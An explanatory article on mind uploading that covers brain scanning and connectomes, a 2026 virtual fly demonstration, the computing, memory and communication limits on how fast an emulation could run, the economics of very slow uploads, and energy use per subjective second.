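# Uploaded minds: speed, backups, energy use, and whether changing their speed makes them safer

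## What is an uploaded mind, and how close is anyone to running one?

An uploaded mind, or upload, is a hypothetical person who runs as software. Engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run the model, which would think, remember and act as the person had. Nobody has done this for any animal. Some scientists and futurists have supported the idea since the 1970s. Advocates claim that an upload could think faster or slower than a living brain, survive accidents through backup copies, recover from damage and change its moods through editing, and use little energy. Some also hope that controlling an upload's speed would make it less dangerous.

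Most technical discussion starts from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) covers the same topics after seventeen more years of progress in neuroscience.

### Scanning, modelling and running

With today's methods, the scan destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To turn the map into a model, researchers give each neuron and each synapse (the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another) an equation and a set of numbers, such as how much input a neuron needs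 before it fires. A computer then works through these equations repeatedly, taking in signals from a real or virtual body and sending commands back to it.

A model of this kind can be a simulation or an emulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes and effects behind that behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent an answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report having none.

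Sandberg and Bostrom use symbols to distinguish simulating a brain from emulating one. The brain's state at time t is x(t), its inputs are I and its outputs are O. A rule f carries the state forward, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X and its own rules F and G simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f once the model's variables are matched to the brain's. No emulation could track a real brain exactly, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and tiny differences at the start then grow until the two diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors stay below the brain's own random noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something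 the person might have done.

How much detail an emulation needs is an open question. The 2008 roadmap considered eleven levels, according to *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025). The coarsest models use one equation for a whole population of neurons, and the finest track individual molecules. Other models fall in between. Some treat each neuron as a single point with one voltage, while others divide it into compartments, sometimes thousands of them, to follow signals along its branches. Added detail should make a model more faithful, but it also requires more measurement, storage and computing.

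### A network of three neurons

A toy network of three neurons, A, B and C, shows what a run is. Each neuron holds a charge that starts at zero. A receives an input of 0.6 from outside at every step. When A fires, it adds 1 to B; when B fires, it adds 1 to C; when C fires, it takes 0.5 away from A. At each step, every neuron keeps half of its old charge and adds whatever arrives from outside and from neurons that fired on the previous step. If the total reaches 1, the neuron fires and its charge returns to zero. The table gives the charges after each update.

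| Step | A | B | C | Neuron that fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | C |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |

The charges after steps 2 and 5 are identical, yet A fires at step 3 but not at step 6, because C fires at step 5 and its signal is still on the way when that step ends. The state of the network therefore consists of the charges plus a record of which neurons have just fired. A snapshot is a stored copy of every variable in the state at one step. If the network is restarted from the full snapshot of step 5, the run continues as before, and A fires at step 8. If the snapshot leaves out the record of C's firing, A fires at step 6 instead.

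A backup is a snapshot kept elsewhere to guard against loss. Two runs that start from the same snapshot stay identical until their inputs differ, and then they become separate branches. An operator pauses the network by keeping its state and no longer applying the rule.

Each update advances the network by an interval of simulated time called the time step. Models of real neurons often use a step of 0.1 milliseconds, but the example here uses one millisecond. A shorter step follows the continuous changes in a living neuron more closely, but Linssen and Koene note that halving the step typically doubles the amount of computing.

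Nothing in the table depends on how long the computer takes to run a step. Wall-clock time is time measured by clocks in the outside world. Subjective time is how long a living brain would take to go through the brain activity that the emulation has run. Philosophers dispute whether it would match the duration the mind felt. The speed factor, k, is subjective time divided by wall-clock time. If the computer takes one millisecond to run each one-millisecond step, k is 1, which is human speed. At a microsecond per step, k is 1,000; at a tenth of a second, it is 0.01; and during a pause, it is 0. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that even a 10% lead in speed gains a mind more than a month in a year.

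### What the claims take for granted

The advocates' case that a simulated brain would be a person depends on three assumptions. One is that a computer can compute the brain processes on which thought depends. Sandberg and Bostrom base this on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, the idealised general-purpose computer of mathematics, can compute anything that a physical process computes. They add that even if the thesis is true, the computation could still be impractical.

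The advocates also assume that a scan can capture enough detail. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, much as someone could copy a program without knowing what it was for. They would need only a complete database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another. But small omissions could be serious. Linssen and Koene observe that if synapses store memories, losing synapses in the reconstruction could leave the upload with a form of amnesia. Commenters on the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disagree about how much error a brain could tolerate. Some note that artificial neural networks survive heavy pruning and added noise. Others reply that random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a missing signalling pathway distorts the behaviour of every neuron that uses it in the same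 direction. The second argument seems stronger, because the known gaps in brain data are mostly systematic.

Finally, the advocates assume that the running program has a mind. The philosopher John Searle rejected this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), arguing that a program only shuffles symbols according to their form, which never amounts to understanding, and that brains cause minds through their particular biology. He compared a program that copies every neural firing in a Chinese speaker's brain to a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes laid out like those neurons. The pipes would reproduce the pattern of firing, but neither they nor the man would understand Chinese. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch also reject the assumption for conventional computers. Their integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how a system's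 physical parts constrain one another, and a conventional computer's circuits score very low whatever program they run. The philosopher David Chalmers defends the assumption by imagining a surgeon who replaces neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The patient's behaviour never changes, and Chalmers finds it implausible that experience could fade away while the patient still sincerely reported it. Behaviour cannot settle the dispute, since both sides expect the emulation to act the same.

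If Searle is right that running a program isn't enough to produce consciousness, restoring a backup wouldn't save anyone's life, and running an upload faster wouldn't give it more experience. Safety depends less on whether he is right, because an emulation without consciousness could still plan, persuade people and build things.

### Where the list of advantages came from

The biologist George Martin proposed an early version of uploading in a short 1971 paper on immortality. He suggested freezing brains until later scientists could read their contents into computers, and expected the resulting minds to far outpace living ones. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a robot surgeon that transfers a brain to a computer piece by piece. The mind could then run much faster, and spare copies would insure it against death. In 1994, the economist Robin Hanson considered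 the economics of copying uploads. He reasoned that if one willing worker could become a million, uploads would take over much of the economy and wages would fall towards the cost of the hardware.

Sotala gathered these ideas into a survey that covers speed, copying and self-modification. It includes Carl Shulman's 2010 suggestion of copying a worker who is rested and motivated, deleting the copy when it tires, and starting again from the snapshot. Sotala also mentions editing an upload to mimic the effects of drugs or surgery. The survey was a risk assessment of what might give digital minds more power than humanity. In the paper, an "advantage" is anything that adds to such power, so several of the selling points of uploading are also reasons to worry about it.

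### The maps so far

By late 2026, complete wiring maps existed only for very small animals. Researchers had mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* about ten times. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. A larger map, published on 3 September 2026, covers a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) reports that this map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and is the first to join a fly's brain and nerve cord through an intact neck. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) puts the number of synaptic connections at 125 million.

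The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes another fly map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that traces how the central nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. The researchers found that local circuits share control of behaviour, which is evidence against the idea that scanning the brain alone is enough.

Among animals with backbones, the zebrafish larva is closest to having a complete brain map. Several teams have imaged its whole brain at single-synapse resolution, and Januszewski and Jain expect a fully proofread map. For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues report a map of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which is 0.2% of the brain and contains about 120,000 neurons. People have proofread only a small fraction of those neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. The largest human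 sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than 0.0001% of the brain, and the team that mapped it had fully proofread 104 neurons.

The cost of mapping neurons is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each finished neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm map and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as the male fly's nervous system, so mapping one at $100 per neuron would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares two estimates for a whole mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected the work to take up to 17 years, with proofreading alone costing $7 billion to $21 billion. The essay's own projection is that five years and $100 million could now be enough, thanks to gels that enlarge the tissue, protein labels that colour each neuron differently and better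 AI tracing. Its author is an enthusiast who has studied the field closely, but nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome records how many synapses run from one neuron to another. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a modeller still has to guess or fit the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues add receptor types, ion channels, the chemical signals that shift whole circuits between modes, and the rules by which synapses change with use. Nobody yet knows how much of this a faithful emulation needs.

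In a small animal, researchers can recover some of the missing numbers by recording neural activity while the animal is alive and adjusting the model until it matches, but these data are limited too. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to detect single spikes. The most complete recordings cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half of the neurons in the worm, usually at 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to follow individual spikes. Few datasets combine activity and wiring from the same animal.

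For human uploading, this gap looks like a harder problem than the cost of mapping. Scientists can take as long as they like to map dead tissue, but recording every neuron in a living mammal runs into physical limits. An upload's makers would have to infer how each neuron behaved from its structure and chemistry alone, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem. They propose learning how to do this in worms, flies and fish, where scientists can measure a neuron's behavior as well as its structure and chemistry, and then applying the results to larger brains.

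### The virtual fly of March 2026

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the startup Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, said it had "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating, beside a flickering image of its brain.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account and did not explain the 91%. The team had combined other researchers' published models. The brain was a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections from the FlyWire map. Much like the neurons in the toy network above, each one gathers input, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. The body was a physics model with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds of simulated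 time, the software turned events such as a taste of sugar into activity in the matching sensory neurons and updated the brain. It then read a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body and moved the body accordingly.

A real fly has over 1,000 such command neurons. Eon used only a few and set by hand how strongly each should affect movement. Controllers already trained to imitate a fly's movements then did the walking and grooming. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* concludes that a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about the brain model. Shiu's original study is better evidence because it compared the model's predictions with real flies. It found that a model combining the fly's wiring with very crude neurons could identify circuits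 for feeding and grooming.

Among other limitations, Eon says its simulation largely lacks hunger, hormones, plasticity and learning. For uploading, the lack of plasticity may be the most serious of these, because a person whose brain connections never changed could not form lasting memories. Other researchers have begun working on the problem. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study of the elephantnose fish that combined a wiring map of part of the hindbrain with other data to explain how that circuit learns.

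Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. Critics reply that any model with real wiring in it, including Shiu's, would then be a partial upload, and the word would no longer be useful. Carboncopies, which itself works towards emulation, asks the field in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* to agree on criteria for success before anyone claims it. According to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), Andregg also said that the fly is conscious in a limited way. The only support for this in the published account is the assumption that the right kind of program has a mind, and this program omits much of what a fly's brain does.

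The male fly map led to a second wave of demonstrations in September 2026, in which virtual flies played video games and steered robots. Mineault examined the projects with public code and found that most lacked a working loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained heavily on one track and could not play others. In some projects, the behaviour came mainly from a flexible program trained on top of the connectome. Mineault still thinks the new map is promising because it includes the nerve cord, which gives modellers a route from brain to limbs that Eon's fly lacked.

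At the human scale, size has proved easier to reach than accuracy. Asimov Press describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of real speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron only about a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has. The Asimov Press essay calls it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer. The critics of Eon's fly expect that even a genuine fly upload will take years more of measuring neurons one type at a time.

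## How much faster or slower than a brain could an emulation run?

Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second. The transistors in an ordinary processor can switch about two billion times a second, ten million times as often. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, used this gap in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue that machine minds could think far faster than biological ones. He defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. An emulation running a million times faster than a brain could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

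Transistors switch ten million times faster than neurons, but that doesn't mean an emulation would run ten million times faster than a brain. Each time a neuron fires, it has combined signals from thousands of synapses and sends its own signal to thousands more, and a computer needs many transistor switches to emulate this. A brain's neurons also all work at the same time, whereas a computer has to share a limited number of processors among the neurons it emulates.

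### Counting the operations

Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for the work involved in simulating one second of brain activity:

work = c₁ × N / Δt + c₂ × F × N × p

Here N is the number of neurons, Δt is the time step, F is the average number of times a neuron fires per second, and p is the number of synapses per neuron. c₁ is the computation needed to update one neuron for one step, and c₂ is the computation needed to deliver one spike to one synapse.

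Simulating one second of activity in a brain of 86 billion neurons, with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, takes 10,000 updates per neuron, or 8.6 × 10¹⁴ in total. If each neuron has 10,000 synapses and fires once per second, the spikes require another 8.6 × 10¹⁴ deliveries. A single two-gigahertz processor core that completed one update or delivery per clock tick would need 860,000 seconds, or about ten days. The emulation would run at roughly a millionth of the brain's speed, even though the processor's clock ticks ten million times faster than a neuron can fire.

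Assuming one tick per update is also optimistic. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simplest spiking neuron model takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. A model that tracks the flow of charged particles through the neuron's membrane takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand, and dividing the neuron into compartments multiplies the number of operations.

The roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain at human speed range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), depending on how detailed the model is. A model of whole populations of neurons needs 10¹⁵, a network of spiking point neurons needs about 10¹⁸, and neurons with detailed electrical compartments need 10²². Adding the cell's metabolism raises the figure to 10²⁵, and a model that tracks how protein complexes are distributed inside each cell needs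 10³⁰. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. If arithmetic were the only constraint, it could run the point-neuron brain at 1.7 times human speed, but the brain with electrical compartments at only 0.00017 times human speed.

Sotala notes that the roadmap gave 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ as the most likely requirement and forecast that this much computing would cost a million dollars sometime between 2019 and 2044. The early end of that forecast was too optimistic, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a supercomputer in El Capitan's class typically costs about $600 million.

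An event-driven program can save computation by keeping a queue of coming spikes and jumping from one to the next, instead of updating everything at every step. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expected little benefit for a brain, because a neuron with 10,000 synapses receives a spike about every 0.1 milliseconds anyway. Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) expect savings of several orders of magnitude. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different baselines. The roadmap's formula already counts computation at a synapse only when a spike reaches it, while the 2025 estimate compares event-driven programs with ones that update every synapse at every step. Event-driven programming therefore saves computation relative to those programs, but it doesn't lower the roadmap's figures.

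### The memory bottleneck

Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the interconnect, the network that carries data between chips, are now the bottlenecks for emulating mammal-sized brains, rather than arithmetic. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and interconnect speed by a factor of 1.4. Over twenty years, those rates make arithmetic about 59,000 times faster, memory about 110 times and interconnects about 29 times. The amount of memory has lagged too. The supercomputer El Capitan does 42,400 times as much arithmetic per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

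For example, by the same report's estimate, simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ FLOPS, which a single top-end graphics processor (GPU) can supply. But it also takes one to two terabytes of memory, four to seven times as much as that GPU holds.

When a neuron fires in a simulated spiking network, the computer has to look up thousands of synapses whose target neurons are scattered across its memory, many of them on other machines. Each lookup leads to only a tiny calculation, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

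*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, about 1% of the peak speed of the 18,432 computers, or nodes, it ran on. Messages between processes averaged 357 bytes, but the network's links work efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes, so the software bundles messages heading the same way.

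CerebroSim can also save memory by not storing synapses. Its synapses are random and never change, so the program can recreate each one from the same random seed whenever a spike arrives. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. An upload could not use this method, because its synapses would hold a particular person's memories and would have to change as that person learned.

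### Why adding processors stops helping

More processors speed up only the work that can be divided among them. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, then n processors speed it up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

If 99% of an emulation's computation can run in parallel, a thousand processors will run it 91 times faster than one would. A million will run it just under 100 times faster, because the remaining 1% still takes the same amount of time. If 99.9% can run in parallel, a thousand processors will run it 500 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 1,000 times faster.

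The single core in the earlier example needed 860,000 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity. To reach human speed by adding more such cores, engineers would have to keep the share of the computation that can't be split among cores below about one part in 860,000, and below one part in 860 million to reach a thousand times human speed.

Some of an emulation's work has to happen in order, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. No processor can compute step 5 of the toy network while another is still working on step 4. The processors also have to wait for one another. In a human-scale simulation described in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), total running time depends on the slowest GPU.

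The results from LineShine show how this limits a brain of fixed size. When Feng and colleagues ran their whole-brain model on four times as many nodes, it ran about 3.8 times faster, which is close to ideal. A model of half the brain ran only about 5.7 times faster on eight times as many nodes, because each node had so little left to compute that the software could no longer fit all the communication into the time spent computing. Sotala suggests that extra parallel hardware might give a digital mind something like a larger working memory instead of more speed. That would be an advantage, but it would also change the mind, since an exact emulation has only as many neurons as the original brain.

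Communication delays also limit an emulation's speed. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop across LineShine's network. If an emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and has to wait for one hop after each step, it waits 10,000 times per second of brain activity, for a total of 10.7 milliseconds. It then can't run more than about 93 times as fast as a brain, however fast the processors are.

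A spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, which eases the speed limit somewhat. In CerebroSim the average delay is about 76 steps, so most messages can arrive late without affecting the result. If every spike that had to cross the network took at least a millisecond to reach its target, the machines could exchange messages once every ten steps, and the limit would rise to about 930 times the brain's speed. Running much faster than that would require a different kind of network.

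### Measured speeds

Most large simulations have run much more slowly than a brain.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed factor (k) | Simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-sized network, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 0.00000024 | Simple neurons; program recreates synapses instead of storing them |
| Patch of cortex, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | IBM Blue Gene | 0.00017 | Six compartments per neuron |
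| Spiking network, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | 4,096 processors | 0.1 | Point neurons, though the synapses could learn |
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 0.0017 | Point neurons; statistical wiring; one part of the brain |
| Human brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 0.008 to 0.015 | Point neurons; wiring inferred from brain scans; too few synapses |
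| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | at least 0.03 | Hundreds of compartments per neuron; cortex only |
| Human brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | not reported | Point neurons; random, fixed synapses; no learning |

Sandberg and Bostrom, who collected the results from 2005 to 2007, warn against treating such figures as a measure of what is possible. Researchers choose a model that fits the computer they have and usually simulate only a few seconds, so they can tolerate a slow run. For example, the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* says scientists want the mouse cortex model for questions such as how seizures spread, which they can study without running it at the speed of a living brain.

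There has still been clear progress. The mouse simulation covers 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), which worked on it with the Allen Institute. The news site GeekWire reports that it took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second. The 2006 model took 5,942 seconds, even though its neurons were much simpler. But the mouse simulation ran on far more hardware and used it inefficiently. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate that it performed 7.31 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, under 2% of what Fugaku can do.

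The best evidence about speed at human scale comes from the 2024 Fudan University simulation described earlier, because *Digital Twin Brain* gives its running time at three levels of activity. Simulating one second took 65 seconds when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times and 118.8 seconds at 30 times. Firing increased more than fourfold while the running time less than doubled, so much of the time must go on work that the computer does whether or not neurons fire, such as updating each neuron at every step. Neurons in human recordings typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so a more realistic level of activity would probably make the simulation only slightly faster.

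*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), an earlier account of the project, explains that GPU memory determined how many neurons each chip could hold. Each GPU had 16 gigabytes, a small fraction of what the latest ones have. Reaching human speed just by adding more of these GPUs would have taken over 900,000, even if the work had divided perfectly among them.

Feng and colleagues report that the main computation in their 2026 simulation took about 2,900 seconds, but they don't say how long a period of brain activity it covered. The run is evidence that a computer can hold and update a network with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, but not that it can do so quickly. The team left out learning because biologists don't yet know enough about how synapses change across the brain. Adding learning would probably slow the simulation, since the computer would have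 to rewrite synapses as well as read them.

Small networks can run much faster. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) describes a full-scale model of a small cortical circuit that ran faster than real time on one ordinary node. Such a circuit covers less than a square millimetre of the brain's surface and can produce a billion synaptic events a second, according to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025). The human cortex covers roughly 200,000 square millimetres, so about 200,000 such nodes could run all of it at human speed if circuits had no long-distance connections. Real circuits do, so the difficulty lies mostly in connecting the simulated circuits.

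A model of a fly's brain fits on one GPU. Zanichelli and colleagues don't report how fast it runs, but their figures imply that updating its 140,000 simple neurons takes at most 5.6 billion operations per simulated second, a small load for a modern GPU even before any optimization. Simulating the synapses adds to the work, but the model could probably still run faster than a real fly's brain.

Another option is neuromorphic hardware, whose chips imitate networks of neurons and compute mainly when spikes arrive. The Hala Point system at Sandia National Laboratories can hold 1.15 billion neurons, a little over 1% of the number in a human brain, and 128 billion synapses. This approach works best with simple neuron models. Models that follow a neuron's membrane continuously are harder to adapt because their state changes even between spikes.

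Zanichelli and colleagues think that a human brain model running at human speed may be feasible in the not-too-distant future, probably on a very large cluster at first. That seems reasonable for the models they have in mind, which have at most five compartments per neuron and can't form lasting memories. If a faithful emulation needs hundreds of compartments per neuron or has to track each cell's chemistry, the first uploads could run far more slowly than people.

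### Life at a thousand times human speed

Better hardware could eventually remove many of these limits. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg calculates that components made of ordinary matter could switch about 10¹⁵ times a second before the energy broke their chemical bonds. Today's processors are about 100,000 times slower. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagined a society in which a typical upload runs about a thousand times faster than a human. At that speed, the main difficulties would be distance and the slowness of the outside world.

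Fast uploads could hold a normal conversation only with others nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. A signal takes at least 2d/c to travel a distance d and back, where c is the speed of light. An upload running k times as fast as a brain would experience that delay as at least 2dk/c. For two uploads on opposite sides of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres apart, the round trip takes at least 0.13 seconds, which becomes more than two subjective minutes at k = 1,000 and 37 hours at k = 1,000,000. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of the speed of light, which raises the wait at k = 1,000 to just over three minutes.

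The same limit applies inside the computer. A signal that takes one millisecond to travel between two neurons in a brain has to arrive within a microsecond at k = 1,000. Light travels 300 metres in that time, so the computer could fill a large building. At k = 1,000,000, the signal would have a nanosecond, so the parts would have to be within 30 centimetres of each other. The machine would then have to remove the heat of its computing from that small space.

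Conversations with ordinary people would be extremely slow for a fast upload. If someone took ten seconds to reply, an upload at k = 1,000 could think for 10,000 subjective seconds, or nearly three hours, before the answer came, whether or not the wait felt that long. A person speaking two words a second would produce one word about every eight subjective minutes.

Running faster would also degrade the upload's senses. Sandberg points out that the world is dim and noisy for a fast sensor. A camera that takes f pictures a second in light of intensity I collects I/f units of energy per picture. If a camera working at human speed collects 10,000 photons at one point in an image, the random variation in that count is about 1%. A camera a thousand times faster collects only ten, and the variation rises to about 32%. At that speed, a musical note of 440 vibrations a second would reach the upload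 at less than one vibration per subjective second, far below the range of human hearing.

A physical body would be just as frustrating. At k = 1,000, if a robot arm took half a second to respond to a command, the upload would wait more than eight subjective minutes. Sandberg notes that response times often grow in proportion to an object's size. By that rule, a body would have to be less than two millimetres tall to feel as nimble as a human one at that speed.

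A fast upload would probably spend most of its time in a virtual world, working on things that exist inside computers, such as mathematics or software. The virtual world would have to speed up by the same factor as the upload. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses needs several hundred trillion operations a second at human speed. At k = 1,000, it would need a thousand times as many, so the environment alone would use a substantial share of El Capitan's capacity.

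These delays matter most for work that depends on the physical world. Sotala discusses a "speed explosion", in which uploaded researchers design faster computers, move onto them and design the next generation sooner. Suppose each generation doubles their speed and takes two subjective years to design. Starting at human speed, the researchers would finish the first design in two years, the second in one year, the third in six months and so on, so any number of generations would fit into four years. Now suppose building each generation's chips adds three months of wall-clock time. Ten generations would need two and a half years for construction alone, and no generation could take less than three months. By thinking faster, the researchers could find better methods that shorten some of the construction, but they could not eliminate the delay.

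Running faster also doesn't give an upload new information. At k = 1,000, the outside world produces only a thousandth as much news or experimental data per subjective hour. Sandberg warns that fast decisions may be no better than slow ones if they are based on too little data. An upload could think very thoroughly about the evidence it had, which would help a great deal with proving a theorem but much less with a clinical trial.

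### The slowest useful speed

Running an emulation slowly is technically easy, because the operator can simply wait between steps. The practical limit is cost. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, describes an argument by Hanson about how slow the slowest uploads would be. An upload that runs at half the speed needs about half as much computing, but it needs just as much memory to hold its brain. Its cost per hour is therefore roughly

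cost = C × k + M

where C is the cost of computing at human speed and M is the cost of memory.

Suppose computing costs $100 an hour at human speed and memory costs one cent an hour at any speed. Running at half speed cuts the total from $100.01 to $50.01. At a ten-thousandth of human speed, computing also costs one cent, and the total is two cents. Halving the speed again saves only half a cent, and no slowdown can bring the total below one cent. Hanson concluded that the slowest uploads would run at about the speed where the two costs are equal, k = M/C, where k is speed relative to a human, M is the cost of memory and C is the cost of computing at human speed.

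Using estimates of the brain's memory and computing needs, Hanson put this speed between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle value of 10⁻¹⁰. At the middle value, one subjective second takes about 317 years, and an upload running since the Big Bang would have experienced about 1.4 years. Grace remarks that immortality at this speed looks a lot like dying. If the society running the upload lasted a thousand years, the upload would experience about three seconds before that society ended.

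The range covers eight orders of magnitude because nobody knows how much memory or computing a brain needs. The argument also assumes that the costs of memory and computing will keep falling at similar rates, as Grace says they did in the past. Supercomputer figures from Zanichelli and colleagues cast some doubt on this, because computing speed grew almost 80 times more than memory capacity between the Earth Simulator and El Capitan. Those figures describe two machines, not market prices. If memory does become more expensive relative to computing, M/C will rise and running an emulation very slowly will save less money.

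The cost of running an upload slowly also depends on the kind of memory that holds it. CerebroSim's whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 nodes just to fit in memory, and running it more slowly would not free any of them. To run an upload very slowly at low cost, an operator would have to keep it on inexpensive disks and load it into working memory for occasional short bursts. One computer could then run many slow uploads in turn, but each turn would involve moving an entire brain's worth of data, and Hanson's simple formula leaves out that cost.

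## Would an emulation use less energy than a brain?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The whole body uses about 100 watts, based on a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day. People use far more energy through housing, transport, industry and food production. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts humanity's total energy use at 20 trillion watts, or about 2,500 watts for each of 8.1 billion people.

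Whether an upload would use little energy depends on whether it is compared with a brain or with a person's total energy use. An upload needs no food, car or heated house, so an emulation that used fifty times as much energy as a brain could still use less than the average person does. This comparison slightly favors uploads, because much of the person's 2,500 watts is fuel burned to make electricity. Power stations lose some of the fuel's energy in the process, so running a computer takes more energy than the electricity it uses. An upload would also depend on industry, including the factories that make its chips.

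### Joules per subjective second

Power alone is a poor measure of an emulation's energy use, because an operator can often lower it by running the emulation more slowly. A better measure is the energy that the emulation needs for each second of brain activity:

joules per subjective second = P / k

An upload uses P/k joules per subjective second, where P is the computer's power in watts and k is the upload's speed relative to a human's. A living brain uses 20 joules per subjective second, while a 20-watt computer running an upload at a thousandth of human speed would use 20,000.

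The 2024 Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons gives a rough idea of current energy needs. According to *Digital Twin Brain*, it ran on 3,503 nodes, each with four GPUs and a 32-core processor. If each GPU, with its share of the rest of the node, drew 350 watts, a reasonable guess for hardware of this kind, the whole machine drew 4.9 million watts. It took 65 seconds to simulate one second, so each simulated second used about 320 million joules, 16 million times as much as a brain uses in a second. That is 89 kilowatt-hours, about what an American household uses in three days. Even if the guess were twice the true figure, the simulation would still have used millions of times as much energy as a brain, and cooling would add to the total.

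Little of that energy went into useful computing. Each GPU could in theory perform about 9 trillion operations a second, but even in the busiest part of the calculation it performed only about 0.15 trillion, because it spent so much time waiting for data.

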